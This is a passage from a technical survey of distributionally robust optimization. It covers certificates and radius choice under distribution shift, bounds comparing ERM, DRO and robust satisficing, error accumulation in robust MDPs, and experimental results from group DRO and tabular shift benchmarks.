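Here the problem is easier when the adversary can leave the training support. With a total variation ball of any radius ρ > 0, the adversary can connect every state to every other, so the optimal robust average does not depend on where the process starts. The span is at most 1/ρ, which is 5 when ρ = 0.2. KL sets can't add connections, so the theorem covers them only if the nominal MDP is already well connected and the radius is below ln(1/(1 − p)), which stops the adversary from removing any transition. Even then, the span can grow exponentially with the number of states. With five states and p = 0.1, it can exceed 11,000.

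The factor of 1/p² is probably unnecessary for total variation. Lu, Chen and Si cite a 2026 result by Yang and co-authors that doesn't have this factor. It needs on the order of SA(span + ρ span²)/ε² samples, but requires a stronger condition on how the states connect.

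## What the theory guarantees after the distribution has shifted

With the sample sizes in the previous section, a learner can compute a robust solution accurately. But how well that solution works after deployment depends on whether the ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution or kernel.

### The certificate

Let ĥ be the predictor that DRO chooses for an ambiguity set U, and let Q be the distribution at deployment. If Q belongs to U, then

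E_Q ℓ(ĥ) ≤ max over P in U of E_P ℓ(ĥ) = min over h of max over P in U of E_P ℓ(h).

The inequality holds because the maximum runs over a set that includes Q, and the equality holds because ĥ minimises that maximum. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that, in a robust MDP, the robust policy's return is at least the robust value if the deployment kernel belongs to U. Kharitenko and colleagues state the supervised version. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, call the optimal value of the DRO problem a certificate of the predictor's performance.

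In the river camera example, where the share of night pictures could be anything up to 20%, classifier B has a certificate that its error rate is at most 8.4%. The certificate holds if the share turns out to be 15%, where B errs on 8.3% of pictures, but fails if the share is 50%, where B errs on 9%. The same can happen in the machine example. For breakdown probabilities of up to 0.2, fast running has a certificate that it is worth at least 7.53, but if the actual probability is 0.3, it is worth only 6.71.

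A certificate limits how bad the outcome can be, but the robust choice may still do worse than the alternative. DRO picks classifier B, for example, but A makes fewer errors whenever the night share is below about 15%.

If a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains Q and the losses have slope at most L, the loss of ĥ under Q is at most 2ρL above that of the best predictor for Q. Any two distributions in the ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the best predictor's worst-case loss over the ball is at most 2ρL above its loss under Q. Since ĥ minimises the worst-case loss, its own worst-case loss, and hence its loss under Q, is no higher than that.

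### Conditions for the certificate

The proof takes the uncertainty set U and its worst case as given, but in practice the learner has to compute the worst case and centre U on data. Duality helps only with the computation, because the dual formulas hold for every nominal distribution and every positive radius, even one far too small for U to contain the shifted distribution Q.

Numerical errors can also invalidate the certificate. For a Wasserstein ball, the computed worst case is too low if the search for damaging perturbations stops at a local maximum. Villuendas and colleagues replace this search with a soft maximum, which also lies below the true maximum, so their smoothed objective is not a certificate for the original ball.

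If the learner centres the set on the empirical distribution P̂, the radius has to cover two gaps, one between P̂ and the nominal distribution and one between the nominal distribution and Q. Wasserstein distance and total variation satisfy the triangle inequality, so a radius equal to the sum of the two gaps is enough. KL divergence does not satisfy it. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study a set with a separate radius for each gap. It contains every P for which some intermediate distribution P′ satisfies

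KL(P̂ ‖ P′) ≤ r and TV(P′, P) ≤ α.

The KL part covers sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and the total variation part covers the shift, which typically does not. For any shift up to α, the probability that the set does not contain Q falls roughly as e^(−rn) with n examples. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a precise asymptotic sense, no smaller set has this guarantee.

Even this smallest set is large. The adversary can put probability α on any outcome, so if the loss is unbounded, the worst case is infinite for every positive α. Setting α to zero does not help, because the set still contains distributions that put probability 1 − e^(−r) (4.9% for r = 0.05) on an outcome that never occurred in training. It contains them because P̂ comes first in the KL divergence here, whereas it came second in the balls discussed earlier.

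Blanchet and colleagues distinguish a distribution shift after training, which DRO addresses, from contamination of the training data beforehand, which robust statistics addresses. DRO gives examples with a high loss more weight, while robust statistics tries to remove or suppress them as probable errors. If a tenth of the river pictures are mislabelled, a DRO adversary that can reweight examples will concentrate on those pictures.

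### A radius for sampling error

When the environment stays the same, the set only has to cover sampling error, and statistics can supply the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, centred a Wasserstein ball on the training sample and used results on how fast an empirical distribution approaches the true one. The radius they need is of order

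n^(−1/max(2, d)),

where d is the dimension of the data. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

The reason is that n points leave most of a high-dimensional space empty. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the learner has a million examples. Cubes that extend 0.117 from each example in both directions along each axis cover at most half of the space. To turn the empirical distribution into the true one, at least half of the probability therefore has to move further than 0.117 in some coordinate.

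This approach fails for continuous data when the ball is defined by a φ-divergence such as KL or χ². Blanchet and colleagues point out that such a ball around the empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the sample, so it never contains a distribution with a continuous density.

Later work obtained radii of order 1/√n by requiring a weaker condition than coverage. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes three such results. One is by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors, who showed in 2019 that this order suffices for structured models such as linear ones. The norm penalty derived earlier makes this plausible. For linear predictors on bounded inputs, the gap between training error and risk is at most of order ‖θ‖/√n. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ adds a penalty of ρ‖θ‖, so a radius of order 1/√n compensates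 for the gap whatever the dimension.

Also in 2019, Blanchet and co-authors required the ball to contain only some distribution with the same optimal parameter as the true distribution, rather than the true distribution itself. When estimating a mean by minimising squared error, for instance, shifting every example by the difference between the sample mean and the true mean gives a distribution with the right optimum, so the ball's radius only needs to equal the size of that difference. With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, each coordinate having variance 1, the difference is typically about 0.03, whereas n^(−1/10) is 0.40. Gao's later finite-sample guarantees, which use a measure of the complexity of the loss functions near the optimum, do not depend on the dimension.

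The same idea gives a usable radius for divergence balls. Blanchet and colleagues report that n times the smallest divergence needed to make the true parameter optimal converges to φ″(1)/2 times a chi-square variable. For KL divergence and a single unknown mean, this gives a radius of 1.92/n for 95% confidence. After 12 breakdowns in 100 fast runs, the radius is 0.0192 and the ball contains breakdown probabilities from 0.062 to 0.188, close to the rough 95% interval given earlier.

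When the set is not guaranteed to contain the true distribution, the one-line proof of the certificate no longer applies. Proofs must instead use properties of the losses, and Chan and colleagues note that they typically need extra conditions on the complexity of the class. According to Blanchet and colleagues, some of the resulting certificates have an additional error of order 1/n.

### Why a shrinking radius does not protect against a shift

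As n grows, all these radii go to zero and the robust predictor converges to the one that is best for the nominal distribution. Shrinking radii suit a set that only has to cover sampling error.

DRO does not converge more efficiently than ERM. Blanchet and colleagues report that, with φ-divergence radii of order 1/n, DRO has the same asymptotic variance as ERM and an additional bias of order n^(−1/2). They accept that this is a valid criticism of DRO if mean squared error is the only criterion, but argue that other criteria, such as fairness and model complexity, also matter.

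If the shift is lasting, collecting more data removes the protection, because the radius of the ball, 1.92/n, shrinks as the number of runs n grows. Suppose the machine breaks down in exactly 10% of its training runs but 30% of the time in use. The KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution is then 0.154. After ten runs the radius is 0.192, so the ball contains the deployment distribution, but after a hundred runs the radius is 0.019 and the ball no longer contains it. The formula is asymptotic and unreliable for ten runs, but it is clear that the operator with less data is accidentally better protected.

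### Guarantees for a fixed radius

To guard against a shift, the modeller can keep the radius fixed. Blanchet and colleagues observe that choosing the radius is then no longer a purely statistical problem, since it depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. With a fixed φ-divergence radius, the learned parameters still converge at the rate n^(−1/2) to the parameters that DRO would give for that radius if the modeller knew the nominal distribution.

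Lee and Raginsky's 2018 bounds concern the loss of the learned predictor in the worst case. They compare

max over P in U of E_P ℓ(ĥ) and min over h of max over P in U of E_P ℓ(h),

where U is a ball of fixed radius around the nominal distribution. If the difference is small, the certificate holds up to that difference for every Q in the ball. Azizian and co-authors gave guarantees in 2023 that also allow a fixed radius and do not deteriorate with the dimension. Li and colleagues attribute this to concentration in the dual problem. The dual contains only an average over the nominal distribution, so the learner has to estimate averages of certain functions well, and averages converge at the rate n^(−1/2) even where the distribution as a whole converges slowly.

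Worst-case results cannot show why a larger radius would be useful. A larger ball has a higher worst-case loss, so the guarantee only weakens as the radius grows, and the formula does not include the benefit of covering a particular target distribution.

### Bounds for a particular target

Li and colleagues therefore bound the excess loss under a given target distribution Q, which is the predictor's expected loss under Q minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor achieves there. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region, that losses lie between 0 and some M, and that no loss changes by more than L per unit of distance in the data. Let W be the Wasserstein distance from the nominal distribution P₀ to Q, and let J₀ and J_Q be the lowest achievable losses under the two. For ERM, the excess loss is at most

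L·W + (J₀ − J_Q) + statistical error.

Moving from P₀ to Q raises the predictor's loss by at most L·W. By the usual uniform convergence argument, its loss under P₀ is at most J₀ plus the statistical error. Adding L·W to this and subtracting J_Q proves the bound.

For DRO with a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the bound becomes

L·max(W − r, 0) + Λ_r + (J₀ − J_Q) + statistical error.

The first term is the sensitivity to shift. It depends only on the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, so it is zero when the ball contains Q. The regularisation penalty, Λ_r, is the amount by which the expected loss of h₀, the best predictor for P₀, rises from P₀ to the worst distribution in the ball. J₀ − J_Q, which Li and colleagues call the environment gap, is the same for every method. If the best possible loss rises from 1 in training to 1.3 at deployment, the gap is −0.3, and no method can avoid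 that increase. The statistical error falls as n^(−1/2), but the constants are large. The ERM bound contains 24/√n times a measure of the complexity of the losses, so with 10,000 examples and a complexity of 1, this part alone is 0.24.

For L = 2, a shift of 0.5 and a radius of 0.3, the sensitivity term falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The penalty can be as large as 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which would bring the sum back to 1.0. The penalty is smaller if h₀ is less sensitive than L allows. For example, if the loss of h₀ rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, the penalty is at most 0.3 and the sum is at most 0.7.

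A smaller upper bound for DRO does not mean a smaller loss. The predictor h₀ satisfies the DRO bound too, because the proof requires only that a predictor's worst-case loss be no higher than that of h₀. With unlimited data, ERM chooses h₀ if the best predictor is unique. In the case with slope 1, the ERM predictor's loss would therefore rise by at most 0.5, although its general bound allows 1.0. DRO appears to have an advantage because its bound depends on how steep the loss of h₀ is, while the ERM bound uses the steepest loss in the class.

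Li and colleagues illustrate the same point with an example. The learner chooses x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1, so the actual loss is the same for all these radii. While the target lies outside the ball, increasing the radius lowers the sensitivity term and raises the penalty by the same amount, so the bound does not change. Once the ball contains the target, increasing the radius further only raises the penalty, and the bound gets worse.

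DRO can still do better than ERM when another predictor is less sensitive to the shift than h₀. Suppose h₀ has an expected loss of 1 in training that rises by 2 per unit of shift in the most harmful direction, and an alternative h₁ has a loss of 1.2 that rises by 0.5. At radius 0.3, their worst-case losses are 1.6 and 1.35, so DRO chooses h₁. After a shift of 0.5 in that direction, h₁ has a loss of 1.45 and h₀ has a loss of 2. The DRO bound does not capture this gain because it uses the penalty for h₀, so it still allows a loss of 2.

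### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, which Long and co-authors proposed in 2023, has no ambiguity set. The modeller chooses an acceptable expected loss τ, and the method finds the predictor with the smallest number k such that

E_P ℓ(h) ≤ τ + k W(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Small violations of τ are acceptable near the training data and larger ones further away. The number k, called the fragility, measures how fast the loss can grow. Li and colleagues write τ as the lowest training loss plus a tolerance ε. Their bound for robust satisficing is

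k·W + ε + (J₀ − J_Q) + statistical error.

DRO's guarantee subtracts the radius from the distance W, while robust satisficing's guarantee multiplies W by k, which is never larger than DRO's factor L. In return, satisficing accepts extra loss on the original distribution, up to the tolerance ε. In the example with the loss |1 − xz|, it chooses x = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.6, its loss is only 0.2 if z becomes 3, compared with 2 for ERM and DRO. Its loss is higher than theirs if z becomes 0.5 (0.8 compared with 0.5) or if nothing changes (0.6 compared with zero).

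Li and colleagues report that, for some convex problems, an earlier paper proved that both methods produce the same family of solutions as their parameters vary. In practice, the choice between them then depends on which parameter is easier to set correctly. Li and colleagues compare the methods by converting the same partial information into a radius and a value of τ.

If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, DRO uses that size as its radius, and its sensitivity term is zero. Satisficing sets τ to the worst loss the ERM predictor could have after a shift of this size. The penalties of the two methods are then equal up to statistical error, but satisficing keeps a sensitivity term of k·W, so DRO's bound is smaller.

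If the direction is known but not the size, the modeller has to assume a size. DRO then takes the distance to the assumed target as its radius, and satisficing takes the ERM predictor's loss under that target as τ. The two methods can choose different predictors. If the assumed shift is 0.1, again in the most harmful direction for both h₀ and h₁, DRO chooses h₀ because its worst-case loss is 1.2, compared with 1.25 for h₁. Satisficing sets τ to 1.2 and chooses h₁, which meets this τ in training with a fragility of only 0.5.

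| True shift | Loss of h₀, chosen by DRO | Loss of h₁, chosen by satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.70 |

DRO does better if the assumed size is right, and satisficing does better if the true shift is much larger than assumed. Li and colleagues prove that satisficing has the smaller sensitivity term whenever the assumed distance is at most 1 − k/L (here, three quarters) of the true distance. Satisficing also has the smaller penalty, up to statistical error, because its penalty depends only on the assumed target, while DRO's depends on the whole ball. If the assumed size is right or too large, DRO has the smaller sensitivity term but satisficing still has the smaller penalty, so the theory doesn't establish which method has the lower bound.

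### Arbitrary shifts and partial knowledge

Without information about the shift, no choice of radius or τ can be justified. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless". They do not prove this, but an example shows why. Suppose that every picture at deployment shows fog, that no training picture does, and that there are two possible deployments with the same pictures but opposite labels. Any classifier's error rates in the two add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them. The training data are the same for both, so the learner cannot use them to tell which deployment it will face.

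If the labels of familiar pictures can change, a classifier can fail even when the pictures themselves do not change, for example through added fog. If an ambiguity set allowed every distribution, the worst-case error bound for every classifier would be 100%. A useful guarantee therefore always depends on excluding some distributions, and the training sample alone cannot justify excluding them.

Sutter and colleagues consider a modeller who knows a few averages of the deployment distribution. In one of their examples, a study of heart disease has too many elderly men, but the modeller knows that the average age in the population is between 40 and 45. They select the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the training distribution among those that satisfy the known constraint, and call it the information projection.

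Suppose the river camera's operator knows only that half of the deployment pictures will be night pictures. The information projection multiplies the weight of every night picture by 5 and of every day picture by 5/9. Under these weights, A errs on 25.5% of pictures and B on 9%, so knowing the share of night pictures is enough to reverse ERM's choice of A. These error rates are correct for deployment if the pictures within each group stay the same.

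Since the learner has only a sample, Sutter and colleagues place a KL ball of radius r around the projection of the empirical distribution and solve a DRO problem over the members that satisfy the constraint. With N examples and K possible outcomes, the probability that the predictor's loss under the true projection exceeds its certificate is at most

(N + 1)ᴷ e^(−rN).

With 1,000 examples, a radius of 0.031 brings the bound below 5% for four outcomes, but 10,000 outcomes would require a radius of about 69, which is useless. The asymptotic version of the bound drops the first factor. The paper also shows that, among methods with the same asymptotic guarantee, this one has the lowest certificate in the limit.

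The guarantee applies to the information projection, but the deployment distribution may be a different one that meets the same constraint. If night pictures also become blurrier, the projection can have the right share of night pictures and still be the wrong distribution. Sutter and colleagues justify the projection with a limit theorem. If a large sample from the training distribution happens to satisfy the constraint, each example in it approximately follows the information projection. This is a good model for a sample that became unrepresentative by chance or by selection on the known feature, but it is less convincing when the environment has changed for some other reason.

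They also prove that every shift within the training support is an information projection for some constraint. But that constraint involves the ratio of the two densities, so a modeller would normally need to know the shift already. Off-policy evaluation, where the task is to estimate the cost of a new policy from an old policy's log, is an exception. A modeller who knows both policies and the transition kernel can compute the ratio from how often each policy visits each state-action pair, even without knowing the costs.

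The modeller can also use other kinds of knowledge to shape the ambiguity set directly. Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio problem in which the modeller uses option prices to estimate how much the market expects each return to vary, then assigns a lower transport cost to changes in returns with high expected volatility. With their squared cost, an observation with twice the average volatility can move √2 times as far for the same transport cost. When a few examples from the target exist, one of the methods they describe intersects a ball around the training sample with a ball around the target sample, which removes distributions that either sample makes implausible.

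### Guarantees over many steps

In a robust MDP, the certificate requires the deployment kernel to lie in the set at every state-action pair the robust policy can reach. With 10,000 pairs and a separate 95% confidence set for each, about 500 sets would miss the kernel. To cover all pairs with 95% probability, one simple approach is to allow each set a failure probability of 0.000005. For pairs with two possible next states, this raises the KL radius from 1.92/n to about 10.4/n and makes the intervals a little more than twice as wide. Covering many pairs is therefore much easier than covering a real change in the environment.

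Errors that coverage does not rule out add up over time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the deployment kernel differs from the nominal one by at most σ in total variation at every state-action pair. One can run the same policy under both kernels and arrange the random draws so that the two runs reach the same next state whenever possible. While they are together, they separate with probability at most σ at each step. After t steps, they have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − σ)ᵗ, and only then can their rewards differ. The difference in value is therefore at most

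Σ γᵗ (1 − (1 − σ)ᵗ) = γσ/( (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γσ) ).

An agent can lose exactly this much. Under the nominal kernel it earns 1 at every step, and under the deployment kernel each step leads with probability σ to a permanent state that pays nothing. The simpler bound from earlier, γσ/(1 − γ)², results from replacing 1 − (1 − σ)ᵗ with tσ. This is accurate for the first few steps, but tσ eventually exceeds 1, which no probability can. For σ = 0.01, the two formulas give:

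| γ | Largest possible value | Simple bound on the change | Largest change that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

An agent can lose half of its value once the radius σ reaches (1 − γ)/γ, which is roughly one divided by the effective horizon. A radius that seems negligible for a single prediction may therefore substantially reduce the value of a policy.

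Wasserstein distances also add up over independent draws. Kharitenko and colleagues show that if the distribution of one draw lies within a transport budget of ρ, the joint distribution of N independent draws lies within a budget of Nρ. Over a hundred steps of independent noise, a budget of 0.01 per step becomes 1 for the whole sequence.

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, ask how much a robust value can understate what is achievable. They assume that the true kernel lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the estimated one at every state-action pair. The adversary may choose a different kernel at each step. The optimal value under the true kernel is then at least the robust value, and summing the series in their theorem shows that it exceeds the robust value by at most

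2ρ L_r (1 + γ)/( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_P) ).

Here L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state, action and next state. L_P limits how much the next-state distribution changes when the current state or action does, and must be below 1/γ. If the estimated kernel is exact, the factor of 2 disappears. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the state.

The theorem compares optimal values, but it also bounds the loss from using the robust policy. Under the true kernel, this policy returns at least the robust value and at most the optimal value, so its shortfall from the optimum is no more than the difference between the two values. This corresponds to the 2ρL bound for a covered target in supervised learning.

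How fast the shortfall can grow with the horizon depends on L_P. For γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.01 and L_r = 1, the bound is 0.38 if the next state does not depend on the current state and action, as in the paper's example of an agent betting on repeated tosses of ten coins. The bound rises to 0.69 for L_P = 0.5 and to 3.8 for L_P = 1, when a small displacement of the state can persist without shrinking. L_P is a property of the true kernel, which the learner does not know, so its value, like the radius, has to come from knowledge of the system.

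## What experiments have found

The guarantees in the previous section hold when the ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution. An experiment whose test distribution lies in that set checks only whether the learner solved the robust problem well enough for the solution to generalise to new data. Testing on data from another state, year or machine also checks whether the modeller chose a suitable set. Most of the large gains below were measured on test distributions inside the set.

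### When DRO returns the ERM classifier

The section on duality showed that, with a 0–1 loss, a φ-divergence ball cannot reverse ERM's ranking of two classifiers. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* and conclude that tuning a classifier by its worst-case error rate over such a ball selects the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

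Learners usually train with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that DRO doesn't help with these losses either when the learner knows the nominal distribution and can choose any function. For the usual substitutes and a differentiable φ, DRO then has a solution that predicts the most probable label for every input under the training distribution, as ERM's solution does.

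DRO and ERM can give different classifiers when data is limited or the class of models is restricted. But the adversary's weight on an example depends only on its loss, so each gradient step of DRO is also a gradient step of ERM with a steeper loss. For example, with the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one, a KL adversary with λ = 1 weights each example in proportion to the exponential of its loss. The learner then in effect minimises the average of 1 + e⁻ᵐ, which, apart from the constant, is the exponential loss, another standard classification loss.

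The gradient weight of an example with margin −3 then rises from 0.95 to 20.1, while that of an example with margin 1 rises only from 0.27 to 0.37. Training puts much more weight on confident mistakes, some of which may be wrong labels, but the goal is still the best classifier for the training distribution.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to let the adversary change only the proportions of groups that the user specifies. For a χ² ball of moderate radius, the worst-case risk is then

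R(h) + √ρ × (standard deviation of the group risks),

with each group weighted by its share of the training data. In the river camera example, the error rates by day and by night have a standard deviation of 14.7 points for classifier A and 0.6 points for B. At ρ = 0.1 the worst cases are 10.5% for A and 8.4% for B, so the learner picks B.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5, which lets an even split between two classes shift to about 95:5. The groups were either the classes themselves or subclasses that the researchers had merged into larger classes. The table gives error rates in per cent for four of the twelve comparisons.

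| Dataset and groups | Ordinary error: ERM | Unrestricted ball | Group ball | Worst case over group shares: ERM | Unrestricted ball | Group ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter, subclasses | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

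The unrestricted ball gave a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, and usually a higher worst-case error too. The group ball lowered the worst-case error in eleven, but the accompanying rise in ordinary error varied widely. On the letter data, the worst-case error fell by 9 points and the ordinary error rose by 17. Hu and colleagues tested on held-out data reweighted with the same groups, divergence and radius as in training, so the test shift lay inside the uncertainty set by construction.

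### Networks that fit every training point

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a method called group DRO, in which the adversary can choose any mixture of some specified groups. The expected loss is linear in the mixture weights, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, and the learner minimises the highest average loss of any group. They show that the adversary's choice can have no effect when the learner is a large neural network, because such a network, unlike most linear classifiers, may make no errors on its training data.

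They formed the groups by combining the label with an attribute that predicts it in most of the training data but not in all:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show a water bird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which the network sorts by hair colour. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs in which such a word occurs but the first sentence does imply the second.

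The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, with ERM before the slash and group DRO after it.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the size of the weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not in the comparison |
| Stopped early | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

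After standard training, both ERM and group DRO correctly classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples. Reweighting losses that are all close to zero changes very little, so group DRO found nearly the same solution as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the same failure on Waterbirds, although their results show a gain of 17 points there. The certificate failed even though the shift was inside the ambiguity set, because the learner computed the worst-case loss from training examples that the network had memorised, and the true worst-case loss was far higher.

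A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting all the training data. ERM then fits the rare groups poorly, because errors there hardly affect the average loss, while group DRO has to keep every group's loss down. Regularisation therefore made ERM much worse on the worst group in Waterbirds, so comparing ERM's 6.7% with group DRO's 86.0% exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. In a separate comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method on validation data. Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points respectively.

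Small groups still generalise worse than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples, where C is a tuned constant. The term is 0.134C for a group of 56 examples and a tenth of that for a group of 5,600, so training prioritises the small group. This raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

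### Balancing the groups without an adversary

A simpler method that also uses the group labels is to sample every group equally often and otherwise train as usual. In the same comparison, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, about seven eighths of group DRO's gain over ERM on those two datasets. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, below ERM.

Balancing fixes the weights in advance, while group DRO adapts them to the losses. In a convex problem, some fixed weights always give the DRO solution, although finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Sagawa and colleagues show with a counterexample that without convexity such weights need not exist. In a simple case, three predictors have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO gives the third, whose worst loss is 0.6. For any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at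 most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the third, so weighted training never produces the third.

Reweighting, like DRO, is less effective when the network memorises its training data. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that importance weights have little effect on neural networks without regularisation. In 2022, Idrissi and co-authors compared simple balancing, which weights groups or discards examples from the large ones, with more elaborate methods on several benchmarks of this type. Balancing matched the best worst-group accuracy and took less time to train. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. On these benchmarks, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the groups, and solving the min-max problem adds a smaller and less reliable improvement.

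### Real shifts in tabular data

In these experiments, the experimenters knew which proportions would change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead used shifts found in real tabular data. Their paper, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, is an earlier version of the study of 172 pairs of distributions mentioned in the background section. They trained 22 algorithms, including DRO methods, on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another, using over 86,000 model configurations.

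In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in P(y | x) explained more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs with mainly this kind of shift.) The last column of the table shows R², the share of the variation in target accuracy between configurations that a straight-line fit on source accuracy explains.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(y \| x) | R² |
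|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

When R² is high, a modeller can choose among methods and radii by their accuracy on the source data. For the traffic accidents, source accuracy is almost useless for predicting which configuration will work in Oregon. This matters for DRO because the modeller has to choose a radius, and Liu and colleagues found that the performance of DRO methods varied strongly with their settings. They also found that a small validation set from the target helps considerably.

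No DRO method performed best across the shifts. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, were competitive without a robust objective, though they too lost accuracy. The later version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extends the comparison to 45 methods and 90,000 configurations and concludes that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model and how its settings were chosen than on the ambiguity set or its radius.

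The target distributions may not have been inside the ambiguity sets. A divergence ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels contains shifts in P(y | x) if the radius is large enough. But the adversary adds weight to the examples with the highest losses, and these may not be the people for whom the relation between census entries and income differs in Puerto Rico.

The test also depends on how well the software solves the inner problem. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a software library with 14 DRO formulations, reports that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for neural networks and tree ensembles. A poor result with these models can therefore come from the approximation as well as from the ambiguity set. For linear models, the library solves the problems exactly or nearly so, but speed depends heavily on the code. With 10,000 examples, a straightforward implementation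 of one formulation took more than two hours, while the library's version took under three seconds.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a higher correlation between accuracy before and after the shift than Liu and colleagues did. The correlation was 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, including DRO and group DRO. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the two accuracies but lowered accuracy before the shift. A model with a narrower gap can still be less accurate both before and after the shift, as a model that falls from 72% to 68% is when compared with one that falls from 80% to 70%. The higher correlation may be due to a different choice of tasks, since Liu and colleagues also found a fairly strong linear relation for shifts in the inputs.

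### Repairing the data instead

Liu and colleagues recommend finding out what has changed between the source and target data before choosing a method. They first train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and use it to reweight both samples towards the inputs they share. They then fit one predictor to each reweighted sample, and train a small decision tree to describe where the two predictors disagree.

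Between California and Puerto Rico, the disagreement was concentrated among college-educated people who worked roughly full time in jobs such as management, finance and law. An investigator can then collect new labels from this group or look for a missing variable. Liu and colleagues added the census variable for English-speaking ability. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico then rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, while its accuracy in California barely changed, from 81.7% to 81.8%.

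Adding one column of data therefore removed about four fifths of the fall. Widening an ambiguity set could not have done this, because the worst case over a set contains no information about which people differ and why. Liu and colleagues say the case is only an illustration, and they could look for the variable only because they had data from Puerto Rico.

### Adapting pretrained models for tables

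Newer work applies group DRO to tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables. TabPFN, the best-known example, takes a whole labelled training table as input and uses it to predict the label of a new row. It gives each training row an attention weight and calculates the probability of each label by adding up the weights of the rows with that label.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a population with two large groups and two small ones. When the large groups made up 90% of the training data and all four groups were equally common in the test data, TabPFN classified about 66% of the test rows correctly but only 31% of those in the worst group. A typical row from a small group placed 23% of its attention on training rows from its own group. Kim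 and colleagues adjusted 8,320 parameters that control attention, 0.016% of the model, to minimise the worst group's loss. The share of attention on a row's own group rose to 56%.

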